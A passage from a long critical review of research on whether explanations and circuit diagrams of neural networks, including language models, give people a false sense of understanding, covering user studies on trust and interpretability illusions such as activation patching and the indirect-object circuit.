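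| After writing an explanation of the model | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the model's estimate for a new borrower would fall into, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest estimate. Online participants answered 2.66 questions correctly on average and supervised participants 2.85, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing.

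Online participants rated their own understanding 0.42 points higher after seeing the explanations. But they had already rated it above 4 after looking at 16 unexplained estimates, so if they were overrating themselves, most of the overrating came before the explanations. Chromik and colleagues tested people's understanding only once, after everyone had seen the explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations raised felt understanding more or less than tested understanding.

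The large drop at the end of the online study is partly a response to low scores. In the original procedure, people's ratings first fall when they write an explanation, but writing one made no significant difference online. Ratings fell only when participants learned how many of their eight answers matched the model's. Someone who learns that she got three right will probably lower her rating even if it was reasonable. The results page also explained the model's estimate for every question, so participants may have noticed complications they hadn't seen earlier.

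The supervised group provides better evidence of an illusion. Their average rating fell by 0.65 points after they wrote an explanation, before they had any marks to react to, and almost half lowered their rating. They also took more care, exploring the explanations for about 10 minutes, compared with about four for the online group. However, the supervised participants came from a university mailing list and the online ones from a recruitment website, so supervision may not be the only reason for the difference.

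It is also hard to say how high the ratings should have been. The researchers had told participants that a 4 meant understanding which facts mattered more than others. A person could know that and still fail to predict whether a new borrower's estimate would be above or below 20%. Online participants' answers were off by 1.22 ranges on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing, so they had learned something about the model. A low test score therefore doesn't by itself show that a rating of 4 was too high.

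### Reading too much into an accurate explanation

People can understand what an explanation contains and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small et al., 2023) tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants read explanations of models that estimate a person's risk of a chronic disease. The researchers chose models simple enough to guarantee that every explanation was faithful.

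Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of how much each health measurement matters to the model overall
- a map of how one person's result would change if two measurements changed
- a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter the person's result
- the model itself, as an equation or a tree of decisions

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. With the bar chart, for instance, participants couldn't infer the statement that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart shows how much a measurement matters, but not whether increasing it raises or lowers the risk.

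On the statements they could check, participants were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the sentence and 50% with the model itself. They did much worse on the statements they couldn't check. The sentence produced the best results here, but only 39% recognised that they couldn't tell, and a third would have got this right by guessing. With the bar chart and the model itself, people who wrongly thought they could tell were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't.

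Xuan and colleagues conclude that easily understood explanations are more likely to mislead, but their results only partly support this. The model itself was one of the hardest explanations to understand, yet people did not read significantly less into it than into the two charts. The question format may also have exaggerated the problem, because people taking a quiz usually expect each question to have an answer.

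Still, people could plausibly over-read circuit diagrams, and a feeling of understanding could easily hide the mistake. A reader of the Dallas diagram might conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku has no other route to "Austin" because the diagram doesn't show one. That conclusion would be wrong, even though the reader had correctly understood every box and arrow.

### Higher ratings without a test

Some recent work still measures only how well people think they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write an explanation of each of seven charts that explain AI models' predictions. The 128 participants saw every chart both with and without its written explanation.

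With the text, average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier experiment with 63 people and text from an older model, GPT-4o, had similar results.

Truss and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether anyone's understanding actually improved, and that the text might have given people either real understanding or the illusion of it. Some real improvement is quite likely, since the text explained how to read the charts. For a picture of a circuit board, it explained that the yellow areas had strongly influenced the model's decision, which many people wouldn't have known.

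The rise in trust may have had little to do with understanding. The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy, so the circuit-board text ended with the statement that such pictures had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Participants who read this had a good reason to trust the system more, whether or not they understood how it worked.

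Statistically, the increase in felt understanding accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust. But each was measured by a single rating, and participants gave both at the same time, so a general liking for the pages with text could have raised both. Many participants also seem not to have read closely. They spent only about 5% longer on pages with the additional text, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 75 of the 128 passed all the attention checks, but the results for those 75 were much the same.

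### Trust in empty explanations and reliance on wrong answers

An explanation can raise trust without containing any information. Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, using a system that recommends food. One group saw no explanations, one saw real ones, and one saw empty ones that had the form of a reason but conveyed nothing. People reported similar levels of trust with the empty and real explanations. The study had only 30 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

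This experiment measured reported trust, but for people who use AI systems, it matters more whether explanations make them act on wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by giving people an AI assistant that was about as accurate as they were. The assistant improved people's results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

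Kim and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern for language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers to general knowledge questions. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The contradictions helped readers notice that the answer was wrong.

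Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, made the task harder. They gave high school graduates a language model's answers to science and maths problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, which few of them could solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had to judge whether each answer was correct, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people, who saw different material alongside the answers:

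| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The figures for wrong answers follow from the other scores that Palod and colleagues report.

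The results don't support the researchers' conclusion that the written reasoning and the one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help. The model's full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only two, and it led to as many correct judgments as the two-sided arguments. The group that saw no explanation did worst on the researchers' measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Each figure for right or wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgments, so most of the small differences could be due to chance.

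Participants also rated the model's reasoning and its summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. This is the opposite of what premise 4 predicts, because the full reasoning was among the best aids for judging the answers. Worryingly, people in four of the five groups still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but one of those groups had no explanation at all.

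The inspectors in the circuit-board text come from a real study, *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (Senoner and colleagues, 2024). Factory workers looked for defects with an AI system's help, and did better when the system highlighted the suspicious part of each board. One likely reason is that they could check the highlighted part themselves, while Palod and colleagues' participants mostly couldn't check the physics. Readers of a circuit diagram are more like Palod and colleagues' participants, since few of them could check whether a feature's label is accurate.

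### Displays that improved tested understanding

Studies in which tested understanding rose but felt understanding didn't are also a problem for Premise 4. Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, compared several explanations of a university admissions system and found that showing the algorithm's inner workings improved only tested understanding. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the amount of information may have overwhelmed people. Seeing the parts of the dismantled stapler similarly lowered people's ratings. The full attribution graph might also leave readers better informed than they feel.

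Diagrams can also help when the alternative is a very long text. Some language models write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) had another language model divide this text into phases, such as finding a first solution and checking it, and write a summary of each phase. They presented the result in two kinds of interactive diagram, one that filled the screen with labelled blocks and one that arranged the phases along a timeline. Readers could open any phase to see the original text.

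Eighteen people each used both diagrams and the plain text, with a different problem each time, and answered questions about the model's reasoning. Their summaries of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with the diagrams and 1 with the plain text. They rated the task as easier with the timeline and less demanding with the blocks.

The diagrams helped most clearly when people estimated how much of its reasoning the model had spent checking its work. The median error was 14.6 percentage points with the plain text and 0.3 with either diagram. But both diagrams displayed that percentage, so people only had to read it off. Neither diagram displayed the point at which the model became confident, and results on that question were mixed. Thirteen people answered correctly with the blocks, 11 with the plain text and eight with the timeline.

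The diagrams did not make people better at judging whether the model's final answer was correct, because nearly everyone could already do this with the plain text. Felder and colleagues also do not claim that the written reasoning matches what happens inside the network. The diagrams may therefore have helped readers understand the text without helping them understand the model's computation.

### Pictures of what a unit responds to

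The studies above explained a model's outputs or its written reasoning. Other experiments have tested whether people can learn what individual parts of a network do. Early circuits research on image classifiers relied heavily on feature visualisations, which are images that researchers adjust until one unit of the network responds as strongly as possible. Much like the label on a box in a circuit diagram, the image indicates what the unit detects.

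In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested feature visualizations, which are synthetic pictures generated to strongly activate a unit in a neural network. They showed people the pictures for a unit and asked which of two new photos would also activate it strongly. People chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the pictures were useful. But people chose correctly 92% of the time when they were instead shown ordinary photos that strongly activated the unit.

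People were also faster and more confident with the ordinary photos. Their confidence rose with their accuracy, as it should when people who feel they understand something actually do. Both experts in neural networks and lay participants did better with the ordinary photos than with the generated pictures.

Choosing between a photo that strongly activates a unit and one that doesn't is fairly easy, because the two photos can differ in many ways. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) used a harder test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They covered a small square of a photo in one of two places and asked people which placement would change the unit's response more. To answer, people had to know which part of the photo the unit was responding to.

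People were right 60% of the time without any pictures and 68% of the time with feature visualisations, a modest gain for pictures meant to show what causes a unit to respond. They did about as well with ordinary photos and other alternatives, at 66% to 67%. Tests with experts led to the same conclusion.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 120,000 answers about units in nine image models. People found none of the newer models easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

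These are the most careful tests of whether people understand the parts of a network. They show that people can learn something about a unit from a few examples, but that their scores depend heavily on what they are asked. A circuit diagram also shows how parts work together, which participants in these experiments did not have to predict.

### Showing people the inside of a language model

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 non-experts to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot running on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. Before chatting with it, 42 of them saw a wheel-shaped chart, based on the model's internal activity, of how strongly it was likely to show traits such as empathy, honesty and toxicity. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

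The researchers calculated the chart's scores from the network's activity. For empathy, they took the model's average activity when it was responding with empathy and subtracted its average activity when it was responding coldly. The result was a list of numbers, *b*, which marks a direction from cold to empathetic. They then recorded the activity, *a*, at the end of the participant's instructions and calculated how far it pointed in that direction:

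*s* = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

A high *s* suggests that the instructions will produce an empathetic chatbot. The researchers rescaled the scores so that participants could compare traits.

After chatting, people who had seen the chart reported more trust in their chatbot than the other group did, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 (*p* = .042). They were no more confident that they could predict its unintended behaviour. They also revised their instructions about as often as the other group and ended up with similar chatbots. They still rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and were keen to use it again.

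The trust result is weak, although the findings appear to fit premise 4. The chart group's trust was already slightly higher before they saw the chart, though that difference could be due to chance. The change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = .437). The difference in final trust (*p* = .042) was the only significant result among ten comparisons of the questionnaire answers. If the chart had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 40%. The comparisons aren't independent, so that figure is only a rough guide.

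The study can't show whether the chart improved participants' understanding, because it tested them only before they saw the chart. They predicted how strongly their chatbot would express each trait, and misjudged 11 of the 15 traits in the analysis. The researchers also compared these predictions with the chart's own scores, not with how the chatbot behaved, and some of those scores measured their traits poorly. When the researchers wrote instructions calling for different levels of hallucination (making things up), those levels explained only 34% of the variation in the hallucination score.

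The chart was sometimes informative. One participant who had asked for truth and honesty saw on the chart that the model wasn't prioritising them, and then received false information from the chatbot. Karny and colleagues suggest that a harder task or more practice might have produced more benefits like this. The firmest result so far is that participants liked the chart very much, but it had no measurable effect on what they did.

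*Neural Transparency* used a chart of scores, without features or arrows. Eidt and Feldhus (2026) came closer to testing attribution graphs in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*. ELIA is a website that shows the inside of a language model in three ways. One is a graph of the active features for a prompt, made with a version of Anthropic's circuit tracing method. A second AI model names the features and writes an explanation of the graph.

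Eighteen computer science undergraduates used the three displays for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Students new to language models got 95% of the questions right on average, those with some experience 98%, and the most experienced 100%. Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap as a sign that the written explanations helped beginners catch up.

The high scores show that students could answer questions about such displays. But everyone had both the displays and the text, so the study can't show whether the graph helped or the text alone would have been enough. The small gap is also not good evidence that beginners caught up. Almost everyone got almost everything right, which left experienced students little room to do better, and a study of 18 people can reliably detect only a large difference. The researchers also checked the explanations of the graphs and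 found that 96% to 98% of the claims in them matched the data. That check compares the text with the graph, so it would miss a mistake in the graph itself.

No published experiment seems to have shown some readers a circuit diagram, given others the same account in words alone, and measured both how well they felt they understood it and how well they did on a test. Premise 4 is therefore unproven for circuit diagrams, and evidence from other displays could support arguments for or against it. Like the coloured loan explanations, the Dallas diagram covers a single case and leaves readers to guess how the model behaves in others. But it also resembles the diagrams of written reasoning, because it replaces something hardly anyone would read.

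## Convincing accounts of networks that proved wrong or incomplete

Someone who understands a circuit diagram perfectly can still be wrong about the model if the diagram is wrong. The argument's fifth premise is that convincing accounts of neural networks have proved wrong or incomplete. Researchers call an explanation an interpretability illusion if it looks valid but doesn't reflect what the network computes. These illusions are easiest to recognise when the system has nothing to explain.

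### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells the story and argues that research on neural networks has the same problem.

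Its simplest example uses BERT, a language model from Google, with all its weights set at random, so the network has learned nothing about language. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, broke the activity in each layer down into patterns, and checked whether each pattern correlated with how positive the review was. Some correlations were statistically significant at the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05.

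At a threshold of 0.05, a researcher who tests 1,000 useless patterns should expect about 50 false discoveries. The standard remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here would lower it to 0.00005. Correcting for multiple tests removes the salmon's apparent emotions, and the researchers expect it to remove random BERT's correlations too.

A correction doesn't help when a real effect is misinterpreted. In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict sentiment from the activity in each layer of a trained BERT model. The probes did far better than guessing in every layer, but probes also did well on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the results for the trained layers were not statistically distinguishable from those. The probes' success is therefore not good evidence that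 BERT works out whether a review is positive.

The likely reason is that "awful" and "superb" produce different activity even in a random network, and a probe can learn which is which. The useful comparison is therefore with random networks. If *k* of *B* random networks do at least as well as the trained one, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

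A probe can read sentiment from BERT's activity, but that doesn't show that BERT learned to compute it. The results don't rule this out either, since BERT's later layers were starting to outperform the random networks. When the researchers tested for parts of speech instead, the middle layers did beat the random networks.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with features. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a small number of active features, much as a transcoder does for attribution graphs. They applied these autoencoders to the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and to versions of the same models with random weights. A second language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether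 the words marked in a text were where the feature was active.

In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The scores fell to roughly chance only when the researchers replaced the input words with noise. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models.

The descriptions of the random models' features may have been accurate, since many of those features responded to only one or a few words and were easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if the model were building more abstract concepts. The scores didn't reflect this difference, so a label can fit its feature very well without showing that the model learned anything interesting.

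### How an intervention can confirm a false account

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that interventions can mislead too. They studied activation patching, in which researchers record some of a model's activity on one prompt and insert it while the model processes another. For example, if inserting activity from "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes the model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", the patched part seems to carry the landmark's location.

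Researchers often patch only one direction in the activity, meaning one combination of its numbers, because they suspect that models store features as directions. They can use an algorithm to search for the direction that changes the output as intended.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the danger with a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three internal numbers:

H1 = *x*, H2 = 0, H3 = *x*

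output = (0 × H1) + (2 × H2) + (1 × H3)

H3 alone produces the output. H1 changes with the input but is disconnected from the output. H2 could affect the output strongly, but it is always zero. Suppose a researcher runs the network on an input of 1 and patches in activity from a run on an input of 5, along a direction that mixes H1 and H2 equally.

1. Between the two runs, H1 differs by 4 and H2 doesn't differ at all.
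2. A patch along the mixed direction has to change both numbers by the same amount, so it adds 2 to each.
3. H1 rises from 1 to 3, which has no effect on the output.
4. H2 rises from 0 to 2, which adds 4 to the output.
5. The output rises from 1 to 5, exactly as if the patched direction carried the input.

The researcher would conclude that H1 and H2 together carry the input, although they contribute nothing when the network runs normally. The patch used the variation in H1 to activate a pathway through H2 that the network never otherwise uses.

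The same thing happened in GPT-2 small on the task from Wang and colleagues' circuit, where the model has to name "Mary" rather than "John" as the person receiving the drink. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction the model uses to represent which name came first, and patched it to make the model output the wrong name. They tried this in one layer's MLP and in the running list of numbers that the layers read from and add to. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. At 100%, the preference is gone on average, and above 100% the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

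| What they patched | In the MLP | In the running list |
|---|---|---|
| The direction the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction no longer looks important once its disconnected part is removed. Patching the MLP's entire activity, which includes that direction, even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues could also find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one doesn't show that the MLP learned anything relevant to the task.

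Makelov and colleagues give the direction in the running list as an example of a success. It reversed the model's choice on 74.8% of prompts, compared with 4.2% for the MLP direction, and it kept most of its effect without the disconnected part. All the information from earlier layers has to pass through the list at that point, so none of it can bypass the patch. They also found that the S-Inhibition heads write to this direction, which fits the role that Wang and colleagues had attributed to them.

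They also found misleading directions for facts, using 40 pairs of facts that the larger model GPT-2 XL knew. Patching along these directions often changed which fact the model recalled, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. Being able to change a fact at some layer is therefore poor evidence that the model stores it there.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion"; Geiger also co-wrote the paper they are answering. They consider these directions to be facts about how networks represent information, and blame the misleading results on how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated them. In their view, finding a direction that reverses 4.2% of choices amounts to finding nothing. They also object that each direction for facts came from a single pair, so there was no reason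 to expect it to work on other pairs.

Their most technical objection is that checking for a disconnected part can reject a true account. In the tiny network, patching H3 gives the correct output of 5. But the direction for H3 also has a part that the output weights cancel, and without that part the patch gives only 1.8. This happens only if the shortened direction isn't rescaled. If we rescale it to full length, the patch gives 5 again, but the misleading mixture of H1 and H2 also gives 5 under the same check. The tiny network is therefore too simple to show whether the check can distinguish a true direction from a false one.

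Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment and got nearly the same figures: intervening in the running list reversed 70% of choices, compared with 4% for the MLP. The two groups therefore agree on where GPT-2 represents the order of the names. They disagree about what to call a direction that can change a model's behaviour but normally plays little part in it. It seems fairly clear that such a direction doesn't belong in a circuit diagram, because a box on the path to the answer implies that the model uses it.

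The Dallas interventions carry less of this risk because Lindsey and colleagues used features that were active on real prompts, rather than searching for a direction that changed the answer. But they pushed those features well outside their normal range, so we can't entirely rule out that the interventions activated dormant pathways.

### Many explanations of one small network

Each account discussed so far had a better alternative, but sometimes a great many accounts pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

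They first tested every possible circuit, deleting the rest of the network each time, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logical operation such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Next they worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for parts of the network that might implement it. They tested only two of the algorithms that compute XOR. Both fitted, with a total of 159 perfect matches to different parts of the network. These matches had to pass a stricter test, in which changing an intermediate step of the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always had to produce the same output.

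Most of these explanations contradict one another, because they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simpler example of how this can happen. Suppose two units, A and B, both copy an input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A matches the network's output for every input, and so does a circuit with only B. Either diagram would look complete while leaving out half of the mechanism. A researcher could detect the omission by setting B to 1 while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit with only A predicts 0.

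The number of circuit interpretations grew quickly with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

It is unclear how far this extends to language models. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several tasks at once, up to about four, and a language model performs far more tasks than that. But a language model also has far more parts in which to find alternative circuits, and nobody can list all the circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out. The results do show that reproducing a network's output, even perfectly, doesn't make a circuit the correct explanation.

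### The indirect-object circuit after publication

Wang and colleagues' circuit for the "Mary" and "John" sentences is a good case to follow because other researchers have tested it often. It was convincing because its procedure was simple, each class of attention heads had a clear function, and the circuit kept 87% of the whole model's preference for the right name when Wang's team switched off the rest of the model.

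Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined that 87%. The score compares logits, which are the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities:

faithfulness = 100 × (circuit's logit for "Mary" − its logit for "John") / (model's logit for "Mary" − its logit for "John")

To measure this, researchers have to decide what "switching off" means. Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of each head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences with different names. The score fell when Miller and colleagues instead used activity from one other sentence. It rose when they switched off individual connections rather than whole heads, with a median well above 100%, although this version of the test best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described.

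The 87% score also depended on the order of the names in the sentence and on whether the researchers averaged before or after dividing. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. These results don't show that the circuit is false, but the 87% partly reflects the choice of test, and a different test might have led Wang and colleagues to draw a different circuit.

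Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked whether six published circuits met three strict standards:

- The circuit and the whole model should outperform each other about equally often.
- If researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the model's performance.
- The circuit should contain no unnecessary connections.

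Two circuits that researchers had deliberately built into networks met all three standards. The indirect-object circuit met none, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect on how well it matched the model.

These standards are very demanding. A circuit that keeps 87% of the model's preference was likely to fail the first one, and Wang and colleagues never claimed a perfect match. The circuit did much better in easier tests, matching the model more closely than random circuits did, even when those contained 90% of the model's connections. So Wang and colleagues had found something real, but their diagram included some unnecessary parts and omitted some necessary ones.

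Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the diagram's recipe, in which the model finds the name that occurs twice, rules it out and gives the other one. They added three words to the prompt, so that Mary and John go to the store, Mary is happy, and John gives a drink to somebody. Both names now occur twice, so the recipe rules out both and gives no answer. Someone relying on the diagram would expect GPT-2 small to be unable to choose, but it still favoured "Mary" over "John" with about 89% confidence.

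The circuit did even better than the whole model. Its preference for "Mary" was 1.3 times as strong, and 2.6 times as strong when the text named Mary three times. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how they had tested the circuit. When they switched off everything outside it, the heads that detect repeated names could receive information only from the second "John". The circuit therefore always ruled out John, who was always the wrong answer. In the intact model, one of the key heads divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary", so the circuit succeeded in a way that the model doesn't.

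Wang and colleagues had reported that the model did worse on similar sentences, but they hadn't tested the circuit on them. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits for the new sentences, they found all the same heads, with some additional connections. The original account was therefore right about which parts matter and roughly what most of them do, but its simple recipe fits the original sentences well and fails on slightly different ones.

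### Three accounts of networks that learn group operations

The first account of the indirect-object circuit was incomplete, which is perhaps unsurprising because the circuit is part of a whole language model. But researchers have also disagreed about networks that have a single hidden layer and only do mathematics.

These networks learn group operations. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both.

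Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks do this with matrices, which are tables of numbers. Mathematicians can represent each element *g* of a group by a matrix *ρ*(*g*), so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. On this account, the network scores every possible answer *c* by

score(*c*) = tr(*ρ*(*a*) *ρ*(*b*) *ρ*(*c*⁻¹))

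where *c*⁻¹ undoes *c*, and tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the matrix. The score is highest when *c* is the correct answer, because *c*⁻¹ then exactly cancels the effect of *a* and *b*. The account was elegant and applied to any finite group. The researchers also supported it with evidence from the networks' weights and by removing parts of the networks.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five or six objects. They found that neurons sort the rearrangements into classes called cosets. One coset might contain every rearrangement that moves the first object to third place. The network can then find the answer by combining information about these classes from many neurons. Another careful team had found a different algorithm for the same problem, and Stander and colleagues pointed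 to the disagreement as a warning about interpretability research.

Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then found structure that both earlier accounts had missed, and used it to partly reconcile them. Their account was detailed enough for them to prove that many of the networks are highly accurate, but they could prove nothing useful from the earlier accounts alone. Both earlier teams had evidently found real patterns in the networks, but neither had fully explained how the networks get the right answer. Explaining a network this small took three attempts, so a first account of part of a language model is unlikely to be complete.

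### What the failures say about diagrams

Premise 5 is well supported. These histories show that an account can look right and pass respectable tests yet still be wrong or incomplete, though the published accounts were more often incomplete than false. The premise doesn't require that the diagrams were to blame, and there is little evidence that they were. Nobody measured whether Wang and colleagues' diagram made readers more confident in the circuit than the text or the 87% did. The group-operation accounts relied mainly on mathematics and experiments. Nobody may ever have believed the accounts of random BERT and the XOR network, since the researchers set out to show that a method could go wrong.

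We also can't tell from these examples how often accounts fail. Researchers chose some of the examples because they expected to find problems, and other accounts have held up better. One circuit that Shi and colleagues tested, which continues repeated sequences in a small model, met two of their three strict standards.

The corrections came from within the field, and some researchers worked on both original accounts and corrections. Bilal Chughtai, who led the first study of group operations, co-wrote the paper questioning the indirect-object circuit's score. Neel Nanda worked on that study and on the paper about dormant pathways. Researchers who work on circuits were evidently willing to doubt them, and they had the models and tools to check. Most readers of a circuit diagram have neither. Wang and colleagues' original figure still shows the recipe without the later results.

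## Whether expertise protects researchers

The argument's sixth premise is that expertise doesn't prevent people from overestimating how well they understand a model. Experts wrote the circuit accounts that proved incomplete, but experts also corrected them. Most of the experiments described so far can't settle the matter because their participants were students or members of the public.

### Explaining one's own subject

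Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, tested whether people who know more about a subject are better at judging how well they can explain it. Participants estimated how well they could explain various topics, then explained them in full. Those with more expertise were more confident beforehand, but they discovered while explaining the topics that they understood them less well than they had thought.

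The results depended on the kind of expertise. In the first experiment, which used topics people knew only from familiarity, those with more education judged their understanding accurately. In the second, well-educated people overrated their understanding of topics related to what they had studied at college. The third experiment traced this to people not realising how much detail they had forgotten. A physics graduate, for example, may remember that she once understood how a transistor works and take this as a sign that she still does.

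Someone who works on circuits every day has less opportunity to forget how they work than a graduate has to forget a college subject. But researchers move on to new projects too. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay that Keil wrote with Richard Shiffrin and Stephen Stigler, points out that scientists usually understand an analysis reasonably well when they submit it for publication, but may later remember little more than the conclusion. The essay adds that short notes may strengthen the illusion instead of restoring the understanding. The Dallas diagram could have the same effect on a researcher who returns to it after a year.

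Other evidence suggests that expertise offers some protection. The Colombian students Gaviria and Corredor tested overrated themselves less if they had taken university courses in the country's history, perhaps because they had studied it recently. The experts in Weisberg and colleagues' original experiment weren't misled by irrelevant neuroscience. However, they were judging other people's explanations. Knowing a lot about the brain makes it easy to spot an irrelevant sentence about it, but doesn't necessarily help someone notice what is missing from their own explanation.

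Skilled people may also be underconfident. A 2025 meta-analysis by Hu et al. concluded that expert learners are the ones who monitor their own learning poorly, and associated this with underconfidence. Expert learners aren't necessarily experts in a subject, but the finding is a reason not to assume that every misjudgment is an overestimate.

### What data scientists saw in the charts

Charts that explain an AI model are much closer to circuit diagrams than college subjects are. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied how data scientists use two popular tools for making them. One tool builds a generalised additive model, or GAM, which is simple enough to plot directly because it adds up a separate contribution from each input:

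score = *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(education) + *f*₃(hours worked) + …

The other tool, SHAP, takes a more complicated model and divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often ran into at work. They then planted examples of these problems in American census data from 1994 and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For 10% of the high earners, they changed the recorded age to 38, the average age in the data, which made the predictions jump at 38. They also split one type of employer into three categories with different names, such as "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker".

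Eleven data scientists explored a model with one of the tools and a printed tutorial. On average they noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Four noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed the duplicate categories. They still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and wasn't sure what caused it, but decided that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

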